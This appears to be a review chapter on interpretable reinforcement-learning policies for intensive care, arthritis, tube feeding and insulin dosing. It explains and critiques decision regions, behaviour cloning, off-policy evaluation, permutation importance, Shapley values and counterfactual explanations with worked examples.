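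A small policy has to leave a lot out, and two research groups decided what to omit by studying clinicians' past choices. One, based at Harvard, MIT and Massachusetts General Hospital, kept only the situations in which clinicians disagree. The other, at Chalmers University of Technology, kept only the treatments that clinicians often choose.

### Finding the situations in which doctors disagree

Hypotension, or low blood pressure, can starve organs of oxygen. Intensive care doctors treat it with the same fluids and vasopressors they use in sepsis, and the evidence on which to give first is mixed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, cite one study that favours an early vasopressor and another that favours fluids. They developed a method that finds where doctors' choices in the records diverge and recommends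 a treatment only there.

The developers used 15,653 stays from MIMIC-III, the Boston database also used to build the AI Clinician. Each patient had at least three mean arterial pressure readings (the average pressure over a heartbeat) below 65 mmHg. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into one-hour steps, described each step with 123 variables, and kept a quarter of the stays for testing. They ignored doses and compared four options: neither fluids nor a vasopressor (83% of steps), a vasopressor alone (12%), fluids alone (3%) and both (2%).

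The method starts with a measure of how similar two patients are. The developers trained a random forest to predict what clinicians did and took its 20 most important variables. They added others that clinicians considered important, such as whether carbon dioxide was within a certain range. Then they fitted a weight *w* for each variable and defined the similarity of two records, x and x′, as

k(x, x′) = exp(−Σ wⱼ²(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²)

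Identical records score 1, and the score falls fastest when records differ on a heavily weighted variable. The developers chose the weights that best predicted treatment, so records count as similar when they are alike in the ways that affected clinicians' decisions.

Two records are neighbours if they score at least 0.95. A treatment counts as an option for a patient if at least 20 neighbours received it, and a record with two or more options is a decision point. Suppose a patient has 90 neighbours, of whom 45 received a vasopressor, 30 received nothing and 15 received fluids. The patient's record is a decision point with two options, a vasopressor or nothing. Fluids are not an option because fewer than 20 neighbours received them.

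The developers then grouped the decision points into *decision regions*. They started with a single cluster and kept splitting it according to two rules. One rule splits a cluster if patients who received different treatments differ by more than one standard deviation on any variable. For example, it would split a cluster whose treated patients had much higher lactate than its untreated ones. This limits confounding by recorded variables, but one standard deviation is a generous allowance. Statisticians who compare treatments using patient records often treat a difference of 0.1 standard deviations as a warning sign.

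The other rule splits a cluster if more than 20% of the paths out of it return within three steps. Without it, the algorithm could learn to keep returning a patient to the same cluster, as if that postponed the outcome forever.

This procedure reduced 102,844 hourly records to 19 decision regions.

### From 19 regions to a policy

Zhang and colleagues next rewrote each patient's stay as a short list of visits to these regions. For example, a patient might spend three hours in region 4 and receive fluids, then ten hours outside any region, then two hours in region 9, where she receives fluids followed by a vasopressor. If she leaves hospital alive, her rewritten history is "region 4, fluids; region 9, both; alive". This history omits the ten hours in between, and Zhang and colleagues assume that, under the policy, clinicians carry on as usual during such periods.

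The developers counted these shortened histories to estimate how often each treatment in each region led to each of the other regions, to survival or to death. They also calculated the average change in blood pressure and other measurements after each treatment. The same counts serve as the model and as the explanation, so a doctor can look up region 9 and see where patients went after fluids and where they went after a vasopressor. The full policy covers at most 76 combinations of region and treatment, compared with 18,750 combinations of state and action in the AI Clinician.

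The rewriting could make fluids look better than they are, a problem Zhang and colleagues do not discuss. If a patient receives fluids, fails to improve and then receives a vasopressor during the same visit to a region, the record lists "both". If the fluids work, it lists "fluids". Some failures of fluids are therefore counted under "both".

With so few states, the developers could use value iteration, a simple algorithm that repeatedly updates each region's value until the values barely change. They solved the problem three times, each with a different reward. The survival reward was 1 for a patient alive after 30 days and 0 for one who had died. The mortality-risk reward penalised each step by the observed death rate for that region and treatment. The blood-pressure reward ranged from −1 to 0 at each step, depending on the average pressure in the next region. Its final value was −1 for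 death and 0 for survival.

All three policies were evaluated with weighted importance sampling, using a score that combined blood pressure during the stay with a penalty for death. Current practice scored −0.67, the blood-pressure policy −0.44, the mortality-risk policy −0.48 and the survival policy −0.30.

These estimates rest on more patients than most. The usual measure is the effective sample size, which for patient weights w₁, w₂ and so on is

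(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Five patients with equal weights give an effective sample size of 5. If one has a weight of 4 and the others 1, it falls to 64/20 = 3.2. Current practice had an effective sample size of 1,000, and the three learned policies had between 705 and 785. Zhang and colleagues report that earlier attempts with the same data reached a few hundred at most. Their own policies had larger effective sample sizes because they depart from practice only where clinicians were already divided, and because a shortened history has fewer probability ratios to multiply. Capping the weights at the 95th percentile also raised the effective sample size but added some bias.

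### What clinicians found in the hypotension policy

The developers put all three policies and current practice in one figure, next to charts of the average measurements in each region. Clinicians who read earlier versions had asked for extra variables and a focus on pressures below 65 mmHg. After these rounds of feedback, the survival policy's advantage over current practice was 0.37, up from 0.15 in an earlier version. Zhang and colleagues report no outside panel and no ratings, so the clinical judgements are the project team's own.

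Much of the policy made sense to them. It recommended less treatment in regions with higher blood pressure, where clinicians also treated less. In 10 of the 19 regions, clinicians' most common choice was vasopressors, with or without fluids. The learned policies recommended vasopressors in 7 or 8. The team considered the lower number plausible because recent studies suggest that intensive care units overuse fluids and that less treatment is sometimes better.

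Region 2 shows how much the choice of reward can matter. Its patients have borderline low blood pressure but reassuring lactate, urine output and oxygen needs. The survival and mortality-risk policies recommended no treatment, while the blood-pressure policy recommended a vasopressor, which clinicians also tended to give. The team suggested that clinicians were reacting mainly to the blood pressure reading. A doctor who sees the three policies together can tell that they disagree about whether to treat the low blood pressure or wait, which a single ranked list would not show.

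In regions 6 and 7, the policies recommended both treatments more often than clinicians gave them. The charts showed that patients in region 6 had already received a lot of fluid and needed a high concentration of oxygen, so doctors might have limited further fluid to keep it out of the lungs. Patients in region 7 had already received high doses of vasopressors. The team concluded that these earlier doses limited the algorithm's recommendations less than they limited clinicians' decisions, and marked both regions for further study.

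Regions 17 and 18 contain the patients with the lowest blood pressure. Clinicians were split over how to treat them, but the blood-pressure policy and a mortality-based policy both recommended doing nothing. According to the team, the algorithm estimated little benefit from treatment because these patients were likely to die whatever doctors did. Earlier sepsis policies had also recommended little treatment for the sickest patients.

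The blood-pressure reward offers another possible explanation. A patient who dies immediately receives a total reward of −1. With the paper's discount factor of 0.98, a patient who passes through three more regions with low pressure, each worth −0.6, and survives receives about −1.76. Her recovery therefore scores worse than an immediate death, and a policy trained on this reward could avoid treatments that keep very sick patients alive. Zhang and colleagues do not raise this possibility. Their evaluation score combined blood pressure and death in a similar way, so it might not expose the problem. One advantage of a readable design is that an outsider can check the reward with this kind of arithmetic.

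Small patient numbers are another reason for caution. The team focused on regions where at least 10% of patients died and at least two treatments had each been given to ten or more patients. A treatment given to only ten patients can look safe by chance. Rare doses can cause the same problem in sepsis policies.

The team also tried to find out why clinicians had departed from the recommendations. For 50 patients whose doctors had chosen something else, they read the progress notes from around that time. The notes contained general plans such as "wean vasopressor as tolerated" but no reasons for specific choices, so the team could not use them to audit the recorded decisions. Zhang and colleagues concluded that other clinicians would have to examine such cases and propose explanations, which would still be guesses about what the original doctors were thinking.

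The policy is also less readable when applied to an individual patient. A doctor can read the average lactate in region 9, but whether a patient belongs there depends on a clustering of many variables. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a region may mix clinically different patients, in which case its averages might describe none of them. They suggest that, after expert review and prospective testing, doctors could turn the recommendations into guidelines that need no computer at the bedside. That would require replacing the clusters with criteria a doctor can apply by hand.

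### Readable models of what doctors do

The Chalmers group worked mainly on rheumatoid arthritis, an autoimmune disease that inflames the joints. Patients usually need treatment for life and see their doctors every few months. They normally start on a conventional drug such as methotrexate. If that fails and the patient has a poor outlook, guidelines recommend adding a newer drug, typically a TNF inhibitor, which blocks a protein involved in inflammation. The guidelines are less clear about what to do if the TNF inhibitor also fails.

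Matsson's doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* (2025), describes how varied the resulting choices are. Among 6,015 patients in a US registry who started their first newer drug between 2012 and 2021, the most common path was to return to a type of treatment they had already tried. For longer treatment sequences, there were almost as many different sequences as patients. Researchers therefore have many strategies to compare but few patients who followed any one of them.

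To build a policy from doctors' common choices, researchers first need a model that predicts those choices. Several groups had already designed such models in forms that people can read. *Explaining by Imitating* presents Interpole, a method that estimates how a decision-maker's beliefs change as new evidence arrives. *Poetree* (2022) uses decision trees that carry a memory of the patient's history from one step to the next. *Contextualized Policy Recovery* (2024) lets the decision rule vary with the patient's context, on the grounds that a single fixed rule describes human decisions poorly. These models are meant to explain current practice, including its mistakes, not to improve it.

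In *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?*, Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2025) tested whether readable models need such machinery to use a patient's history. They measured accuracy with AUROC, on which guessing scores 50 and perfect prediction scores 100. For arthritis, an ordinary decision tree scored 96.5 when given the latest measurements, the last treatment and simple summaries of earlier visits, such as running totals. A neural network that received the whole history scored 96.8, and the type of tree introduced in *Poetree* scored 90.0. For sepsis, the ordinary tree scored 92.3, the neural network 95.7 and the *Poetree* type 77.0.

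Most arthritis patients stay on the same drug, so a model can predict treatment accurately and still reveal little about how doctors decide when to change it. A tree given only the patient's last treatment scored 94.7, while one given only current measurements and patient characteristics scored 58.8. In the sepsis data, Matsson found that models using only the last treatment did much worse for patients whose condition was changing quickly, and a recommendation matters most for those patients.

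### A policy made from common choices

*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Rao and colleagues, 2025) turned such a model into a treatment policy. Behaviour cloning means training a model to imitate recorded decisions. A 2018 critique by Gottesman and colleagues had found very few patients whose treatment matched a learned sepsis policy, and the new method is designed to avoid that problem. Fredrik Johansson worked on both papers.

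The method uses one decision tree to predict whether the doctor will change the treatment and another to predict the new treatment. A third tree covers the first treatment decision. A single tree repeated the same rules in separate branches for each previous drug, so splitting the task made the model easier to read. It also raised accuracy for arthritis from 92.0 to 94.9. Splitting did not help with sepsis, where doctors adjust treatment continuously and don't naturally separate deciding whether to change it from deciding what to change it to.

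Each path through a tree ends in a group of patients whom doctors treated in similar ways. The new policy can recommend only the *k* most common treatments in the group. It can choose among them in two ways.

An invented dataset contains 200 visits at which a patient with moderately active disease who was taking a conventional drug alone changed treatment. The reward is 10 minus the patient's score at the next visit on the Clinical Disease Activity Index (CDAI), which runs from 0 to 76. The reward is therefore positive when disease activity is low and negative when it is higher.

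| New treatment, with a conventional drug | Visits | Share | Average CDAI at next visit | Average reward | Rank by frequency | Rank by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNF inhibitor | 120 | 60% | 12 | −2 | 1 | 3 |
| JAK inhibitor | 60 | 30% | 9 | +1 | 2 | 2 |
| Other biologic | 20 | 10% | 7 | +3 | 3 | 1 |

Ranking by frequency puts the TNF inhibitor first, so with *k* = 1 the policy always recommends it. With *k* = 2, it drops the other biologic and rescales the remaining shares, so it recommends the TNF inhibitor with probability 0.6/0.9 = 67% and the JAK inhibitor with probability 33%. In practice, the doctor would see both options and use these percentages as a guide when choosing between them.

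Ranking by outcome reverses the order. The outcome rule recommends the JAK inhibitor when limited to the two most common treatments, and the other biologic, based on 20 visits, when limited to three. If CDAI scores within each treatment have a standard deviation of 10, the 95% range for the JAK inhibitor's three-point advantage over the TNF inhibitor is about −0.1 to 6.1, so even that difference could be due to chance. The other biologic's two-point advantage over the JAK inhibitor is much less certain.

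Either ranking can be shown with a reason. For the frequency ranking, a doctor might read: "The patient takes a conventional drug alone and has moderate disease activity. At 200 similar visits, doctors chose a TNF inhibitor 60% of the time." This fully and accurately explains why the treatment ranked first, but it is not a medical argument for the treatment. The reason for the outcome ranking is closer to what a doctor wants to know, because it describes how patients fared, but confounding can distort it more directly. If doctors reserved TNF inhibitors for patients with worse joint damage, and the tree did not separate those patients, the poor average outcome for TNF inhibitors would partly reflect the damage.

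The example also shows that copying the majority does not always help. Under current practice, the group's average reward is 0.6 × (−2) + 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = −0.6. If everyone received the most common treatment and its average reward stayed the same, the group's average would fall to −2.

In the real method, the doctor can also leave the treatment unchanged. Suppose only 7% of patients in a group change treatment at a given visit. Staying on the current drug then has a probability of 93% and ranks first, while a TNF inhibitor chosen in 60% of changes has a probability of 0.07 × 0.6 = 4.2%. When the outcome rule compares staying with switching, it takes the average for staying from one tree and the averages for new drugs from the other. These averages may come from rather different patients, since those who stayed were often already doing well.

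### Why common choices are easier to evaluate

Off-policy evaluation has more matching records when a policy recommends common choices. In the example, the frequency rule has 120 matching visits with *k* = 1 and 180 with *k* = 2. The outcome rule has 60 with *k* = 2 and 20 with *k* = 3.

The gap widens with each visit. If a patient faces four decisions with these proportions, there is a 13% chance that all four match the most common treatment, a 66% chance that all four fall within the two most common, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that all four match the rarest. Raising *k* in the frequency rule therefore makes the estimate more reliable by moving the policy closer to current practice, and the researcher can decide how close to make it.

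Matsson and colleagues tested the method on 1,565 arthritis patients and 11,482 sepsis patients. The arthritis patients could receive any of eight types of therapy. For sepsis, the researchers kept the AI Clinician's 25 dose combinations and its rewards of +100 and −100, but used only the first 24 hours of data. They repeated the whole procedure on 50 random splits of the data.

| Policy | Arthritis: estimated value | Arthritis: effective sample size | Sepsis: estimated value | Sepsis: effective sample size |
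|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −1.1 | 779 | 71.6 | 2,297 |
| Most common treatment | 0.7 | 406 | 74.1 | 64 |
| Three most common, by frequency | −0.5 | 639 | 75.1 | 629 |
| Best outcome among the three most common | 3.2 | 17 | 85.3 | 7 |
| Deep Q-learning | 0.0 | 5 | 89.3 | 2 |
| Random treatment | 1.7 | 1 | 97.9 | 2 |

The random policy's estimated value for sepsis implies that about 1% of patients would die if doctors picked doses at random, compared with 14% in the records. This estimate is worthless because its effective sample size is only two patients. Deep Q-learning's estimate of 89.3 is no better supported. Matsson also trained an arthritis policy by first clustering the patients, as the AI Clinician's developers had, and found an effective sample size of 3 out of 779. Letting the policy take every action with a 1% probability raised it only to 5.

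The estimates for the frequency rule have far more support. For sepsis, always choosing the most common dose implies a death rate of about 13%, but the middle half of the 50 results ranged from roughly 9% to 17%, which includes the clinicians' own rate. Allowing the three most common doses gives a similar estimate with a much narrower range. The outcome rule scored higher for both diseases but lost most of its support, and the researchers advise interpreting its results with caution.

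For arthritis, the most common treatment was worth 1.8 CDAI points per visit more than current practice. Matsson and colleagues describe the ranges for the two policies as well separated. However, these ranges cover only the middle half of the results from different splits of the same patients, so they do not reflect errors that affect every split.

One such error could come from patients who stay on a drug because it works. Suppose 90 people in a group stay on their drug and have an average CDAI of 8 at the next visit, while 10 switch and have an average of 18. The group's average is 9. If the tree treats all 100 as interchangeable, the method will estimate that keeping everyone on their drug would lower the average to 8. But the 10 who switched were probably doing worse to begin with, and staying might not have helped them. Splitting patients into small enough groups would reduce this error,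 but each group in these trees must contain at least 1% of the records.

Matsson and colleagues also tried policies that switched treatments more often than doctors did. For most values of *k*, estimated disease activity fell further, but the uncertainty rose sharply. The estimates support both switching more often and following the most common choice, which is usually to stay on the current drug. Each approach could suit different patients, but confounding could also explain part of either result.

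The researchers compared the arthritis trees with guidelines and with treatment patterns they had described earlier. The trees matched on several points, such as starting most patients on a TNF inhibitor, which is evidence that they describe actual practice. The researchers did not report asking rheumatologists to judge the resulting recommendations.

The Chalmers group has also used a readable model of clinicians to inspect other people's policies. Matsson explains that the model selects a few real patients, called prototypes, who represent typical treatment situations. The researcher then compares what clinicians and the new policy would do for each one. A comparison using ten sepsis prototypes showed that the AI Clinician used vasopressors more aggressively than doctors in one common starting situation, and that the policy's estimated value was less certain there. A doctor can read that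 patient's chart and judge whether the treatment makes sense, which is hard to do from a single score for the whole policy.

### Rare treatments and shared mistakes

A policy limited to common choices can't recommend a treatment that doctors seldom use, even if it is the best one. It may also repeat mistakes that many doctors share. If 60% of doctors choose the worse of two treatments for a group of patients, a policy that follows the majority will recommend that treatment to everyone in the group.

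Matsson and colleagues accept that their policies may not be the best the data could yield, but argue that "what cannot be evaluated has limited practical value". A policy that recommends rare treatments may be better or worse than current practice, and there is no way to tell which from the records. They also argue that because their data come from many doctors, the most common choice draws on collective expertise, and that following it would reduce medically unjustified differences in care.

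The reply is convincing about rare treatments. A high score based on two or three patients is no reason to prefer an unusual drug, and a trial would test it better. The reply is less convincing about shared mistakes, because pooling many doctors' decisions cancels out individual errors but preserves those that come from common training, outdated guidelines or habit. Evaluation can catch some of these, since a majority choice with poor results will lower the policy's estimated value. But the estimate is an average over all patients, so gains in large groups can hide harm in a small one.

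Readability also helps with some shared errors. For example, the arthritis data include the patient's type of insurance. If doctors gave less effective drugs to people on Medicaid and the tree split patients by insurance, anyone reading the tree could see the split and object to it, whereas a neural network could learn the same pattern without making it visible.

Where doctors disagree, Zhang and colleagues' method can depart from the majority's choice, because it compares the outcomes of the competing choices. But before learning begins, it removes every situation in which doctors agree. If nearly all doctors undertreat a certain kind of patient, those patients will not appear in any of the 19 regions, and a clinician who reads the whole policy will find no sign of the problem.

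## Tube feeding and insulin: which patient features drive a recommendation

Researchers can read directly from a short decision tree which patient features lead to a treatment, but with a neural network that has a hundred inputs, they have to estimate how much each feature matters. They usually change or hide a feature and measure the effect on the output. The estimate depends heavily on which output they measure and what they substitute for the hidden feature.

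### DeepEN

Tube feeding, or enteral nutrition, delivers liquid food to the stomach or intestine of patients who can't eat enough. Guidelines set targets mainly by body weight, but trials comparing generous with cautious feeding have had mixed results, and staff often depart from the targets as a patient's condition changes. *DeepEN* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a neural network on the records of 11,378 intensive care patients in Boston to recommend calories, protein and water every four hours.

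The network receives 102 variables, 39 of which describe how fast a measurement has been changing. For each of the three components, it recommends one of four levels, which divide the recorded doses per kilogram of body weight into quarters. Of the 64 possible combinations, only 51 occur in the records, and DeepEN chooses among those. During training, conservative Q-learning lowered the values of combinations with little support in the data, to limit overestimation.

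The main reward was +15 if the patient survived intensive care and −15 if not. Smaller intermediate rewards depended on glucose, phosphate and sodium. For each of these, *u* is the distance from the middle of the target range, divided by half the width of the range. The reward was 1 − |u| inside the range and 1 − (u² + 1)/2 outside it. The target range for phosphate is 2.5 to 4.5 mg/dL, so an average of 3.0 after a feeding decision earns 0.5, while an average of 1.5 earns −1.5. The developers scaled these smaller rewards so that their total for a typical patient was a fifth of the reward for survival.

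The estimated death rate was 18.8% under DeepEN and 22.8% under the clinicians. Tan and colleagues estimated each policy's value and converted it to a death rate, using the relationship between value and mortality among patients treated by clinicians. But improving laboratory results can also raise a policy's value, so the same value may correspond to a different death rate under a new policy. When the developers trained DeepEN without the laboratory rewards, its estimated mortality was 22.1%, close to the clinicians' rate.

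Tan and colleagues also found that patients whose feeding departed further from DeepEN's recommendations were more likely to die, after adjustment for age, sex, weight and a severity score. They found no such link for departures from a random policy. This is a better check than the unadjusted sepsis plots, in which random doses looked as good as learned ones, but adjusting for four variables can't account for everything that makes a patient hard to feed. The published results may also contain an error, because the coefficients for all four adjustment variables are identical in the sodium and mortality regressions, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

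### Permutation importance

To find out which features drove the feeding decisions, Tan and colleagues trained random forests, as the AI Clinician's developers had. For each of calories, protein and water, one forest predicted the level clinicians chose and another the level DeepEN recommended. The researchers ranked the features by permutation importance.

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts after someone shuffles one of its inputs. Suppose a forest correctly predicts DeepEN's calorie level for 70% of records. The researcher shuffles the column of body weights, so that each record has some other patient's weight but is otherwise unchanged. If the forest is now right for only 45% of records, the importance of weight is 25 percentage points. If shuffling sodium instead reduces accuracy to 68%, sodium's importance is 2 points. Researchers usually repeat the shuffle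 several times and average the results.

Body weight and the time since feeding began were the most important features for both clinicians and DeepEN, across all three components. After those, urine output, creatinine (a blood test of kidney function), phosphate, sodium and the shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure) were more important in the forests for DeepEN than in the clinicians' forests. Tan and colleagues concluded that DeepEN goes beyond weight-based rules by adjusting feeding to how well the patient's organs are working.

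The importance of weight is hard to interpret because the levels are already doses per kilogram. Tan and colleagues call it clinically expected, since guidelines set calories and protein by weight, but if clinicians gave everyone the same amount per kilogram, weight would not help to predict the level. Weight may matter because heavier patients get less per kilogram. For example, 240 kilocalories over four hours is 4 per kilogram for a 60 kg patient, which is the third level, but 2 per kilogram for a 120 kg patient, which is the second. Guidelines also recommend fewer calories per kilogram for patients with obesity. As with the AI Clinician's forests, the ranking doesn't show whether DeepEN recommends more or less feed for heavier patients, or whether it has copied a habit or a guideline.

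The prominence of phosphate and sodium is also less surprising than it seems, because the developers rewarded DeepEN for keeping both in range.

### What the forests leave out

The forests are surrogate models, so their importance scores describe DeepEN only to the extent that the forests reproduce its choices. Tan and colleagues do not report how often they did. Because each level covers a quarter of the recorded doses, guessing would match DeepEN's choice about 25% of the time. A forest that matched it 40% of the time would still produce a ranking of features, but that ranking would explain little about the policy.

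High accuracy would support the chart but would not prove that it shows the features DeepEN uses. If DeepEN responded only to urine output, a forest could still predict its recommendations well from creatinine, since both reflect kidney function. The chart would then show creatinine as important instead of urine output.

DeepEN's network receives the previous doses of calories, protein and water and the running totals of calories and protein. Tan and colleagues deliberately left such variables out of the forests because they predict the next dose too easily and could hide the clinical reasons for it. But if DeepEN's rule were "one level higher than last time, up to the maximum", the previous dose would be the real reason for each recommendation. A forest without that variable would have to predict the level from the time since feeding began, and time would appear as a main driver.

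Even the contrast between DeepEN and clinicians could arise partly because DeepEN's choices are easier to predict. DeepEN always makes the same choice for the same inputs. The clinicians' choices come from many people with different habits, who also respond to things missing from the record, such as vomiting. A forest can detect a weak dependence on sodium more easily in a consistent policy than in a noisy one.

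A researcher could test DeepEN more directly, without a forest, by shuffling one input to the network and counting how often the recommendation changed. This would show whether the forests had described DeepEN correctly. The clinicians have no network to test, so analyzing their decisions still requires a surrogate, and using forests for both does make the two analyses more comparable.

Tan and colleagues also compared how clinicians and DeepEN combined the doses, using heat maps for each pair of components. During the first three days, clinicians mostly gave low levels of everything, and later they raised calories, protein and water together. DeepEN increased feeding more gradually, sometimes changed protein without changing calories to match, and tied water more closely to the amount of food. The maps faithfully describe DeepEN's choices but don't explain them. They also show a possible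 weakness. Clinicians gave calories and protein at the same level in about two-thirds of the recorded steps, so when DeepEN separates the two, it relies on the remaining third, where some combinations account for only 0.1% of all steps.

### Shapley values

Permutation importance gives one ranking of features for a whole set of patients. To understand why a system made a recommendation for one patient, a doctor needs a score for each of that patient's features. Shapley values provide these scores. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) applies them to policies by treating the features as the team and the policy's output as the winnings.

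For a system with *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

The sum covers every group *C* of the other features, including the empty group. The term v(C) is the output when the system receives only the features in *C*, and |C| is the number of features in *C*. The formula is equivalent to revealing the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change in output when feature *i* is revealed.

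Suppose a feeding system compares a lower and a higher calorie dose using two features: whether the patient is in shock and whether her phosphate is low. Low phosphate can be a sign of refeeding syndrome, a dangerous shift in body salts when a starved patient starts to eat. The system's action values are as follows.

| Patient | Lower dose | Higher dose | Lower minus higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shock, normal phosphate | 8 | 9 | −1 |
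| Shock, normal phosphate | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| No shock, low phosphate | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Shock, low phosphate | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The patient is in shock and has low phosphate, so the system recommends the lower dose, with a value of 2. If the four kinds of patient are equally common, the average value of the lower dose is 5.5. Knowing only about the shock, the expected value is 3, the average of 4 and 2. Knowing only about the phosphate, it is 5. The Shapley values are therefore:

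Shock: ½ × (3 − 5.5) + ½ × (2 − 5) = −2.75

Low phosphate: ½ × (5 − 5.5) + ½ × (2 − 3) = −0.75

The two numbers add up to −3.5, which is exactly the difference between this patient's value and the average. Shock has a much larger influence, but it reduces the value of both doses equally, so it doesn't explain why the system recommends the lower one. A doctor who saw only these two numbers might think it does.

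| Output to explain | Average | This patient | Due to shock | Due to low phosphate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the lower dose | 5.5 | 2 | −2.75 | −0.75 |
| Value of the higher dose | 5 | 0 | −2.75 | −2.25 |
| Lower minus higher | 0.5 | 2 | 0 | +1.5 |
| Probability of the lower dose | 57% | 88% | 0 | +31 points |

The lower dose ranks first entirely because of the phosphate. Explaining a ranking therefore requires the Shapley values for the gap between two options, which are one option's values minus the other's.

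The last row uses a common formula, the softmax, to turn the action values into probabilities. With two options, the probability depends only on the gap between their values, so explaining either one leads to the same conclusion. With three or more, explaining the probability can mislead. Suppose the lower and medium doses each have a value of 2 and the higher dose has a value of 0. The lower dose then has a probability of 47%. If some feature makes the medium dose very bad, that probability rises to 88%, and the explanation attributes the increase to that feature, even though the feature hasn't made the lower dose any better relative to the higher one.

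For a policy that always outputs a single action, Qian and colleagues also give a version of the formula that averages the actions. This makes sense for dose levels, where the average of levels 1 and 3 is level 2, but not for a numbered list of unrelated services, where the average of services 1 and 3 is service 2, which may be something neither patient should get.

### How to fill in a missing measurement

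A network needs a value for every input, so to compute v(C) we must fill in the features treated as unknown. We can draw their values at random from all patients, or only from patients who resemble this one on the known features. The two methods give the same answer when features are unrelated, as in the example above, but clinical measurements are usually related.

A hypothetical policy recommends less water whenever creatinine is high and ignores urine output. Half of all patients have high creatinine, half have low urine output, and 90% of those with low urine output also have high creatinine. For a patient with both, the policy recommends less water.

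| What the policy knows | Chance of "less water", drawing from all patients | Chance of "less water", drawing from similar patients |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| Low urine output | 50% | 90% |
| High creatinine | 100% | 100% |
| Both | 100% | 100% |
| **Shapley value of urine output** | **0** | **20 points** |
| **Shapley value of creatinine** | **50 points** | **30 points** |

Drawing from all patients gives the right answer about this policy, but drawing from similar patients gives urine output 40% of the credit, even though changing it would never change the recommendation. The second approach could therefore wrongly suggest to an auditor that a policy used a patient's type of insurance.

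Drawing values from all patients can create patients who could not exist. DeepEN's inputs include heart rate, systolic blood pressure and their ratio, the shock index. If the first two stay at 80 and 120, the shock index must be 0.67, but a random draw might make it 1.5. The network's training data contained no such record, so its output for one may be meaningless. Permutation importance has the same weakness, since shuffling a column breaks its links with the others. Qian and colleagues draw from similar patients for this reason.

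Neither approach is right for every purpose, so a chart of Shapley values needs a note on how its makers filled in the missing features. Researchers can also treat closely related measurements as one feature and hide or reveal them together. In the example, "kidney function" would then get all 50 points under either approach. Grouping also leaves fewer combinations of features to evaluate. With 102 separate features there are about 5 × 10³⁰ combinations, so programs have to estimate Shapley values from a sample.

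### Policies with many actions

Shapley values explain one decision at a time. SILVER (Li, Siddique and Cao, 2025) uses them to build a readable surrogate for the whole policy, but the original version worked only with two actions. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) extended it to more than two.

Their method calculates the Shapley values of every feature in each situation the policy has encountered, then groups the situations by these values into as many clusters as there are actions. For each pair of clusters, it finds the situation closest to the midpoint between them, where the policy should be close to switching actions. The original SILVER assigned an action to each of these points based on its position. With many actions, a point can lie near several clusters, so Qian and Zhao instead label each point with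 the action the policy chooses there. Finally, they fit a decision tree or a regression to the labelled points. With one point per pair of clusters, a policy with 9 actions yields only 36 points, and one with 18 actions yields 153.

In ReShap, Qian and colleagues run the policy for 1,000 games and fit the surrogate to every situation that arises, instead of searching for boundary points. They still calculate Shapley values, but only as a separate measure of which features matter.

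Both methods have been tested only in games, mostly the Atari games Ms Pac-Man and Road Runner. Decision trees did well. In Road Runner, which has 18 actions, ReShap's trees scored 98.9% and 102.7% as much as two of the policies they imitated. Linear regression scored almost nothing, because it treats the numbers that label the actions as points on a scale. A third policy pressed the same button throughout both Atari games, so every surrogate matched it perfectly, which made the result uninformative. Care data can cause a milder form of this problem. In the hypotension records, a surrogate that always predicted "no treatment" would agree with clinicians 83% of the time.

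Qian and colleagues also tested ReShap on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft whose inputs have names such as speed and angle. Patient records also have named inputs, so they resemble this game more than the Atari games, where the 16 features came from an image-processing network and have no clear meaning. The trees did worse on Lunar Lander, earning between 46% and 82% of the original policies' scores. For one policy, the tree chose the same action in 78% of situations but earned only 46% of the policy's score, while a logistic regression chose the same action in 73% of situations and earned 198%.

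Qian and colleagues conclude that the score should be the main measure of a surrogate and agreement a secondary one. That is reasonable if the surrogate will replace the policy, but agreement matters more if the surrogate is meant to explain it, because a surrogate that scores twice as high as the original is clearly doing something different. Agreement also needs to be measured on the tree that people read. ReShap's published trees are only three levels deep, while the reported results come from the full trees.

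### Changing the insulin doses

A doctor cannot learn from feature scores whether a different treatment would have worked better. Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, address that question for people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies make little or no insulin. An automated system gives a small dose of insulin about every three minutes. Dong and colleagues take an hour of its decisions and look for a slightly different series of doses that would have controlled blood glucose better.

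They first define the distance between the original doses *a* and the alternative doses *a′*:

D = Σ |aₜ − a′ₜ| / (|aₜ| + δ)

δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The distance measures relative change, so changing a dose from 0.05 to 0.04 units adds about 0.2, while changing one from 0.02 to 0.03 adds about 0.5. If the original dose was zero, a tiny amount of insulin can add a lot to the distance, depending on δ. The method will therefore tend to adjust existing doses before it adds new ones.

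The problem is to find the alternative with the smallest *D* whose total reward *G* is higher than the original's. The reward is highest when glucose is between 90 and 140 mg/dL, and the system loses points when glucose is too high or too low. In the researchers' example, the original hour's reward was 12.8, and the best alternative's was 13.7, at a distance *D* of 1.13.

A computer can't easily search all possible series of doses, so Dong and colleagues solve a softer version of the problem. They train a second policy to maximise G − λD, where λ sets the penalty for changing the doses, and run it on a simulated patient. With λ = 1, as in the experiments, the example alternative would score 13.7 − 1.13 = 12.57, less than the 12.8 for leaving the doses alone. The softer version can therefore reject a change that solves the original problem.

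Some doses should not be open to change, for instance because a doctor has prescribed them. Dong and colleagues therefore set the dose by a fixed rule in certain states. In one version, the patient must receive 0.03 units whenever glucose is below 100 mg/dL. In another, she must receive whatever the original system would have given at that level. The simulator follows the fixed rule until glucose leaves the range, and the new policy chooses doses only outside it.

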